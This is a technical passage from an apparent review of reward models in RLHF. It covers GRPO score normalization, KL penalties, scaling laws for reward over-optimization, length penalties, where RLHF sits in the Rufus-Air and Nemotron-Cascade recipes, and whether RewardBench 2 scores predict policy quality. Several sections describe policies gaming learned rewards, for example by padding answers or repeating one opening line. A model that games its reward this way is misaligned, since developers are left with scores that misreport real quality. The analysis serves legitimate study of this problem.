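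Raychev and colleagues caution that their main result compares two complete recipes, because the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in reasoning. The experiment covers one domain, creative writing, and one model family. Gold is itself an answer-only Qwen3 judge trained by supervised fine-tuning, just like the judges that did better. On stories unlike any in the training data, answer-only judges may share Gold's quirks, and policies that learn those quirks would get high ratings from Gold whether or not people liked the stories. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't test it.

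The researchers also tried another judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, on the best stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. The researchers call this inconclusive, and I agree that it doesn't settle whether answer-only judges have any advantage. But it is evidence against an advantage as large as the one Gold measured, since Gold's ratings in those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80. The new judge used different criteria, so the figures needn't match, but a gap of 18 wins suggests that much of the measured advantage is specific to Gold.

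The stories also support this conclusion. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the answer-only policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. Few human readers would want that repetition, but Gold compared only two stories at a time, so its comparisons could not show how common the line was across the whole set.

A thinking version of Gold, or a panel of human readers, would show how much of the result depends on the reference judge. For now, an answer-only judge is the sensible default for creative writing, because it takes much less compute and neither study shows that a reasoning judge trains a better policy.

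## How is the score used in reinforcement learning, and at which point in the recipe?

A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so a score of 9.6 alone isn't enough to determine whether the policy should produce more answers like the one scored. Developers have to turn the scores into a comparison, and then keep the policy from over-optimizing for them.

### From a raw score to a training signal

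Amazon's Rufus-Air and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade both make this comparison with GRPO, the algorithm that also trains reasoning judges. Suppose the policy samples four answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them 9, 7, 6 and 6. GRPO subtracts the mean, 7, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.22, which gives +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. If the reward model had scored all four answers 10 points higher, these values would be the same. GRPO therefore works well with reward models trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, because that loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt and subtracting the mean removes it.

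Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Scores of 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 give the last answer a normalized score of +1.73, and so do scores of 5, 5, 5 and 9. Noise in a near-tie therefore has as much influence as a real difference. Chang and colleagues dropped the division in Rufus-Air's search stage, where a language model grades the answers. With nothing else changed, the version without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation, with held-out scores of 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the version with it. The same test would be worth running with a scalar reward model, whose scores they also describe as noisy.

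NVIDIA's team kept the same division. They sample eight answers to each prompt from the policy and update it once before sampling again, so it always learns from its own current answers. The reward model scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If the reasoning never ends, the reward model is given the whole unfinished text, which it usually scores low because its training data included no such text.

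They also penalise answers that mix other languages into a reply to an English prompt, giving them the lowest score in the batch minus 10. If one of the two answers that scored 6 above instead got −14, the four values would become +0.75, +0.54, +0.43 and −1.72. The penalty would increase the standard deviation so much that the other three values would be nearly equal, so the policy would learn from that prompt to stick to English but almost nothing about quality.

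### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many developers follow InstructGPT in charging the policy for drifting away from its starting model. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the penalised reward is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy gives an answer 22,000 times the probability that the starting model gave it, the logarithm of that ratio is about 10, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.5 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Some programs put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

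NVIDIA's final recipe has no KL penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* presents the penalty as one of three ways to stabilise training when it is at risk of collapsing. Another is to average the loss within each answer first, so that long answers don't outweigh short ones. The third is reward shaping, which normalises the scores within a group and then squashes them into the range from −1 to 1 to limit the effect of outliers. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run. Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark scored by a language model, and style control corrects for factors such as length and formatting.

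| Reward model | Methods used | Best step | Arena-Hard | With style control | AIME 2025 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | KL penalty, averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the small reward model, each added method let training run longer and raised the plain Arena-Hard score. But reward shaping lowered the style-controlled score and the maths score, so the policy may have used the extra steps to learn style. All three runs include the KL penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

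With the large reward model, dropping all three methods did no harm. This fits the team's view that a good reward model needs less protection, but the two reward models were used to train different policies. For the same reason, the jump from 50.8 to 90.0 can't be attributed to the reward model.

### Reward over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Measuring the effect with people would have required a huge number of labels, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy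 against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

They optimised using either PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, with no KL penalty, or best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-N has a known KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

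$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ for best-of-N, where the gain is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$, and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (made-up values), the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. By a divergence of 25 the gain has vanished, and going further makes the policy worse than it was before any optimization.

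Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they sampled 60,000. This successful prediction is the most convincing evidence, because a formula with free constants can fit many curves.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the score fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. For one proxy, four passes over the same data gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over four times as much data did much better. The extra epochs did no harm in this case, which is another small piece of evidence on the one-epoch rule.

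Gao and colleagues found that the widely used KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds generally, a developer who can monitor true quality and stop at the peak gains little from the penalty.

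They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be copied to the other.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score, but errors that grow on answers unlike the proxy's training data could. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in proxy score is then a gain in gold score, and the other half comes from selecting answers whose noise happens to be high. The policy improves more slowly than the proxy score suggests, but it keeps improving.

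The main limitation is the gold judge, which gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike people, and shared its architecture with the proxies. This setup can show how a proxy drifts from the gold judge, but not how far either is from human opinion. It is still used because it is cheap, including in the 2026 comparison of thinking and answer-only judges.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted the results well when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold score, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Replacing RLHF with DPO therefore removes the need for a separate reward model but doesn't prevent over-optimization.

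### How much optimization a preference set can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can improve on the starting model by more than

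$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

Both halves of the bound follow from the fact that the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the average. Picking the best of $m$ answers produces a KL divergence of about $\log m$, so a policy limited to a divergence of $K$ can gain about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data term, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about the rest, so a policy can at most find the best of those $2pM$. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, further optimization can't help and may do harm.

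Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons appear to add little once the dataset is large. If every answer suited every prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 would raise the ceiling by about 3%. Doubling a dataset of a few hundred comparisons would raise it much more.

The independence assumption is false for language models, because a reward model can learn from one pair that invented citations are bad and apply this to answers it has never seen. The experiments therefore support the rule better than the proof does. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. They report that their formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation and fits clearly better than linear or square-root growth in $M$.

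They optimised by best-of-N and by reweighting the starting model's answers according to their proxy scores. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation, so developers probably can't use the rule to set the KL limit in a GRPO run. The rule does suggest that runs should be short when the preference set is small.

### Length penalties

One of the easiest ways for a policy to exploit a reward model is to write longer answers. When NVIDIA trained a policy against its 7-billion-parameter reward model, the reward rose largely because the answers got longer. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

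To control length, they cap the policy's reasoning and answer at 12,000 tokens combined. An answer cut off by the cap usually gets a low score because it is incomplete. Chang and colleagues instead subtract from the score of over-long answers in proportion to their length, but only if the raw score is positive. One reason for such a rule is that a penalty that shrinks scores toward zero would raise a negative score, for example from −4 to −2, and so reward the policy for writing too much.

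Because negative scores are exempt from the penalty, the result again depends on where the reward model's zero lies, a problem GRPO had removed. Suppose a long answer scores 4, a short one scores 3, and the penalty for the long one is 2. The short answer wins, 3 to 2. If the reward model scores everything on another prompt 10 points lower, a similar pair gets −6 and −7, no penalty applies, and the long answer wins. Subtracting the group's mean score before applying the penalty, and dropping the exception for negative scores, would avoid this.

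However, controlling length doesn't remove over-optimization. In the 2024 study of DPO-like methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still eventually fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. A policy that can't gain from longer answers can still exploit other weaknesses in the reward model.

### The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air

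RLHF is the last stage of the Rufus-Air recipe. By then, answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harm or incoherence. Chang and colleagues wanted RLHF to make the answers concise, helpful and harmless. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers.

The reward comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. Using it kept the recipe reproducible and avoided the need to collect new labels, although Skywork's Llama-based model of the same size scores higher on RewardBench 2.

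Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, and trained the policy on several sets of prompts:

| Prompt source | Original size | After filtering | Average tokens, chosen and rejected | Reported result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 1,055 and 624 | None |
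| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 439 and 373 | Reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | 79 and 73 | Unfiltered prompts harmed coding and instruction following; the final run used the filtered set |

The remaining negative finding is that prompts from the instruction-following and agentic stages were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints.

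None of the three negative findings includes before-and-after numbers, so readers can't tell whether HelpSteer3 lowered the policy's scientific reasoning score by one point or ten. The findings also don't cover Arena Human Preference, so it is unclear why HH-RLHF was chosen over it. The filter's effect is hard to judge too, because it removed about a third of HH-RLHF for faults in the released answers, but RLHF used only the prompts. Prompts with faulty answers may tend to be bad themselves, although the report doesn't show this.

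The HelpSteer3 result is the most interesting because HelpSteer3 supplied many of the pairs used to train NVIDIA's reward model, and NVIDIA's team drew their RLHF prompts from that model's training data. They chose those prompts after finding that unfamiliar ones often made training unstable or made it collapse. They also left out maths and competitive programming, and report that including maths prompts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. The difference between the two projects suggests that prompts should match what the reward model can score reliably, and that HelpSteer3 isn't a bad source of prompts in general. NVIDIA's reward model was also nine times as large as the other project's, which may matter just as much.

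For the final run, Chang and colleagues used the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts, with GRPO and the length penalty. Each iteration used 768 prompts with five answers each, and they released the checkpoint from iteration 29. If every iteration used new prompts, the policy had seen about 22,000 prompts by then, less than a third of the set. NVIDIA's RLHF stage ran for around 800 steps and used about seven times as many answers.

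This short run produced the following changes on Arena-Hard v2, where Claude Sonnet 4 compares each answer with one from an old GPT-4 model:

| Arena-Hard v2 prompts | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 | +5.99 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 | +14.41 |

These win rates are the main evidence that the stage worked. The training and held-out reward curves can't show this, because both use the Skywork model's scores, which would keep rising even if the policy were over-optimizing them. The win rates use a different judge, but they come from a single run, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

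The side effects of RLHF seem to have been small. On the benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored during the stage, scores moved by at most 1.3 points. The score on Seal-0, a search benchmark, fell from 54.0 just before RLHF to 51.4 just after it. Chang and colleagues don't attribute the drop to any one stage, but if it is real, the timing means RLHF caused it. The other two search benchmarks barely changed.

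The model still scored lower on creative writing than GLM-4.5-Air, which comes from the same base model and scored 60.3. Chang and colleagues haven't tried a reward model tuned for style. The earlier stages may also have weakened creative writing too much for a short final stage to restore it.

### Before or after the reasoning stages?

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easy to exploit. They run the stages with the most reliable rewards first, and argue that this shortens the time during which the policy can exploit a weak one. The argument is a bit loose, since the length of the RLHF stage determines that time regardless of when it runs. Putting RLHF last does prevent later stages from building on bad behavior the policy learned in RLHF, but it also means no later stage can correct that behavior.

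NVIDIA's team did the opposite. They ran RLHF straight after SFT, followed by instruction following, maths, code and software engineering, and they do credit it with better reasoning. These are the results for their 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction following | After maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
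| IFEval (instruction following) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 |

The code score rose by 10.5 points in a stage with no code prompts. NVIDIA attributes this to RLHF making the model less verbose and repetitive, so that it solved more problems within the token limit. Its reasoning did get much shorter on coding problems. However, the 12,000-token cap also penalized long reasoning, and would have done so with almost any reward model. Running the stage with the cap but a much cruder reward would show how much of the improvement depends on learned preferences. There is a hint in NVIDIA's ablation of reward model size on another policy, where the choice of reward model changed code scores by less than 1%.

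RLHF also lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.7 points. The team attributes the drop to prompts that overlapped in meaning with the test's, and to a reward model that gave higher scores to qualities that conflict with strict constraints. The next stage more than recovered the loss, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 2 points. This is the best argument for running RLHF early, because a later stage with verifiable rewards can repair the damage from a learned reward. The chat gains also lasted, and the finished model scored 87.9.

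Training for the models that always reason used the learned reward again in the instruction-following stage. An answer that breaks any constraint gets 0, and one that meets them all gets 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1. The bonus depends on how the answer's reward model score compares with the scores of the other answers to that prompt. Without it, a terrible summary would get the full reward as long as it stayed under a 300-word limit.

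Neither report publishes a proper test of where RLHF should go. NVIDIA's team tried other orders. They say that running instruction following before RLHF gave "much worse results" and that an early version with maths and code first was less successful. They give no figures for either, and their stage-by-stage results cover only the order they chose. Chang and colleagues compared two positions for instruction following but not for RLHF, and they describe their order as one that worked, not one they showed to be the best.

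Both choices may be sensible. NVIDIA had a large reward model, trained on the same prompts it would later score responses to, and a verbose SFT model that needed to become more concise before maths and code training. Amazon had a small, ready-made reward model that was unreliable on many prompts, so using it only for a short stage at the end limited the harm from its errors. A developer with a weak reward model has little reason to copy NVIDIA's 800 steps. The obvious experiment is to train the same model twice with the same reward model, once in each position, and compare the finished models.

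### Learned rewards in recipes built from specialists

By 2024, developers were already giving learned rewards a smaller role. According to the Interconnects recipe review, Meta used a reward model only for rejection sampling in each of Llama 3's six rounds and did no reinforcement learning against its scores.

Later that year, Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The recipe still included a reward model, but mainly as a starting point for the value model, the network that PPO uses to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Tülu 3 reports that the verifiable rewards worked better alone than with the reward model's scores added.

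This is consistent with NVIDIA's success with a combined reward, because the two teams combined the rewards differently. When a developer adds the scores, a well-written wrong answer can score higher than a clumsy correct one. NVIDIA's rule prevents this by using the learned score only to distinguish between answers that have already passed the check.

Many 2026 recipes train separate specialists and then merge them into one model. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced, each specialist goes through SFT and reinforcement learning in its own domain. A general "student" model then writes its own answers, with a specialist in the relevant domain as its teacher. Training minimises a KL divergence to move the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The drift penalty uses the same quantity, but with the starting model in place of the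 teacher.

The distillation step needs no reward model, because the teacher's probabilities provide a signal for every token. A learned reward can still shape a specialist before the merge, and is most useful in domains with no reliable check, such as writing or general chat. The student would then copy whatever the specialist learned, including any tricks for getting a high score from its reward model. NVIDIA found while building Nemotron 3 Ultra that teachers from very different training pipelines didn't combine well, partly because the student's answers were unlike the data those teachers were trained on. A specialist might have the same problem if training on a learned reward moves it far from the shared starting model.

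A learned reward can also be used after specialist models are merged. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined its specialists by SFT and then ran one reinforcement learning stage across mixed tasks, where a learned reward could naturally be used to judge general quality.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super without this kind of merging. The model went through three rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then a software engineering stage, and finally a traditional RLHF stage. Timbers calls the gains from that last stage massive, and suspects that other developers dropped RLHF partly because it went out of fashion. NVIDIA has therefore run RLHF first in one recipe and last in another.

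## Does a higher benchmark score make a better reward model for training?

The surest way to compare two reward models is to train a policy with each and see which policy is better. Doing this for every candidate is too expensive, so developers rely on benchmarks, which test how well a reward model ranks labelled answers. A benchmark is a good guide only if its scores predict the quality of the trained policy.

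### How the benchmarks work

The first RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with one good answer and one bad one. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the good answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A coding item, for example, pairs a correct program with a buggy one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) points out that many of the chat pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which developers also use to test finished chat models. If a developer picks a reward model on those prompts and then tests the policy on them, the second test partly repeats the first.

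About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked all of them for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. People wrote some of the answers, and 20 models generated the rest.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
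| Maths | 183 | An answer with the right result |
| Safety | 450 | An answer that handles a potentially harmful request properly |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the actual prompt, not to a slightly different one |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers over every wrong one |

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt.

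Some of the wrong answers in the factuality domain are ordinary model mistakes, while others come from models that Malik and colleagues prompted to insert subtle errors. Reward models were worse at detecting the ordinary mistakes. A policy in training makes ordinary mistakes, so a benchmark that relied only on planted errors would probably make reward models look better than they are.

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Picking one answer from four is also much harder than picking one from two. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 70% of the time would rank it first only $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time. The real figure is usually higher because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct answer, so a high score helps that answer in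 all three. In *RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark, one reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% and picked the right answer from four 49.2% of the time.

The highest score in the 2025 RewardBench 2 paper is 84.1, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter generative judge, scored 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5. The best score for precise instruction following was only 66.3. In 2026, Weng and colleagues reached an overall score of 85.1 with a combination of rubric, overall mark and coded checks.

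Which reward model scores higher depends on the benchmark. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models and judges could adapt to what a user wants. Each of the 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, and for each answer a language model wrote a prompt that only that answer suits. In one item about armed robbery, one answer is a precise legal definition and another is a chatty explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. The Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had higher pairwise accuracy on RMGAP than the Llama version (70.0% to 68.0%), but the Llama version scores higher on RewardBench 2.

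Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. The Qwen3 reward model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time. This is a bit worrying for training, since part of the reward depends on how a prompt is phrased. But Zhou and Li haven't tested whether their scores predict RLHF results, and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

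### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in practice, starting with best-of-N sampling. They generated 16 answers per prompt with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on seven benchmarks that include maths, coding, factual questions and chat. For each of 113 reward models, they then took the answer it scored highest on each prompt and graded those answers as if they were the only ones Tülu had given.

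The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with these results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The factuality domain was the best single predictor. The maths domain predicted maths and coding results especially well, which suggests that a developer with a narrow use in mind should check the matching domain as well as the average.

However, the setup favored a high correlation. The team also tried generating the answers with stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were already right, so the choice of reward model mattered less and the results were less informative. Using the weaker SFT model instead is reasonable for testing a benchmark, but the 0.87 correlation may not apply to a developer whose model already gets most answers right.

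A high correlation across 113 reward models of very different quality is also little help in choosing between two good ones. The paper lists individual results for 17 of its own reward models. Eight of these come from the Tülu line, used matching prompts, and scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Among those eight, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is only about 0.35. That figure is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the benchmark is better at separating good reward models from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

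### Reinforcement learning with 17 reward models

The same team used these 17 reward models to train the Tülu SFT model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The "best-of-16" column shows the same reward models' results from the first experiment, which used a different set of tasks, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
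|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu line, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Tülu line, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Tülu line, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score didn't produce a better policy. The one that scored 55.5 trained the best policy, at 60.7, while the one that scored 68.5 trained a policy that reached 59.8. All nine results are close to the 60.3 that Tülu 3 8B reached with DPO. Perhaps the prompts, the starting model or something else limited the policy to about 60, and any decent reward model could be enough to reach that score. An average over nine tasks can also hide real differences on one of them.

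The benchmark did detect bad reward models, so a very low score is a good reason to reject one. The team deliberately trained three reward models on data with flipped preferences, and the lower a model scored, the worse the resulting policy was. The one that scored 6.1, far below chance, had learned to prefer wrong answers, and training with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but one of them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same model line as the policy. They trained two of the reward models only on Skywork's pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. These two also did worse than the nine in the first row, though by a smaller margin.

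Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different model lines here, but they share a pretrained model. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement in PPO. They didn't test, for instance, a Qwen reward model training a Llama policy. The effect may be larger across model families, but this experiment can't show that.

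The best-of-16 column shows that the Llama-based reward models picked better answers than any of the others, and all of those answers came from the same Tülu model that PPO started from. So these reward models could judge the policy's answers well at the start of training. The problem must come from something that PPO does and best-of-16 doesn't.

One difference is that PPO can move the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-16, which has a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and the reward model scores those more distant answers less accurately. This could make a policy improve and then collapse, but the team reports the best checkpoint of each run, not the last, so the improvement should still show. Results this close to the starting score look more like a policy that never learned much.

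PPO's value model is another possible cause. If the RewardBench 2 experiments initialized the value model from the reward model, as Tülu 3 did, a Llama-based reward model also gave the Tülu policy a Llama-based value model, and that mismatch might have hurt training. The scale of the reward scores could also matter, because PPO weighs them against a KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a somewhat smaller penalty and the gap remained, which makes scale a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

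Their advice is to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished model, which means training a new one on the same preference data, starting from a checkpoint in the policy's own lineage. This is sensible for anyone able to do it, although the evidence comes mainly from three Llama-based models and one policy. Choosing a reward model by its score on the first RewardBench or RM-Bench wouldn't have avoided the problem, because the Llama-based models also scored highest on both.

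### Accurate scores that barely differ

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the size of the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this can make an accurate reward model slow to learn from. They define reward variance as the spread of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt:

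$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

Here is a small made-up example. A policy can give three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | Policy's probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
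|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20% | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Worst | 50% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Average score | | 0.507 | 0.23 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00006 | 0.114 |

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number per answer, and a training step changes each number by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. For the best answer, the increase is $0.2 \times 0.013 = 0.0026$ with model A and $0.2 \times 0.67 = 0.134$ with model B. Model B ranks one of the three pairs wrong, but the policy learns to give the best answer about 50 times as fast with it.

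Multiplying model A's scores by a large number would work in this example, but a single rescaling can't fix the tiny gaps between likely answers if the same reward model gives very different scores to answers that the policy almost never produces. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their results don't just reflect the choice of units.

They prove that raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it scores a single very good answer far above everything else. The second proof covers only the simple kind of policy in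 the example.

The experiments are closer to practice. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied how many of the pairs were on-policy. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps. Each reward model then trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, in three separate runs. The table shows three of the five trained reward models and both versions of ArmoRM:

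| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse by exploiting the reward models' errors.

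After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy hurts training, because the comparison covers only six reward models, and one of them is the flattened ArmoRM, which has perfect accuracy and low variance by design. Razin and colleagues also note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the result. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, which fits the theory that training needs both.

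The flattened ArmoRM is artificial, so the last two columns of the table may be more useful to developers. Of the three trained reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs was the best at judging the dataset's answers and the worst at judging the policy's. An ordinary benchmark uses other models' answers, so it would probably have ranked this model first. In these experiments, reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimization. This is another argument for including on-policy pairs in the training data and for testing a reward model on the policy's own answers.

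A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model differed between policies, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most. But true quality didn't improve as much because RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate.

This theory might explain the puzzle in the RewardBench 2 experiments. If the Llama-based reward models ranked the Tülu policy's answers well but gave them similar scores, they would do very well in best-of-16 but the policy would improve slowly in PPO, as the results show. Measuring the spread of their scores on those answers would be a simple way to check.

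GRPO may be less affected if it divides by the standard deviation within each group. The best answer in the three-answer example then gets about +1.7 with model A and +2.0 with model B, so nearly all of model B's advantage disappears. But the division also magnifies noise, so training with a low-variance reward model might be unreliable instead of slow. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

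### Testing on the right prompts and answers

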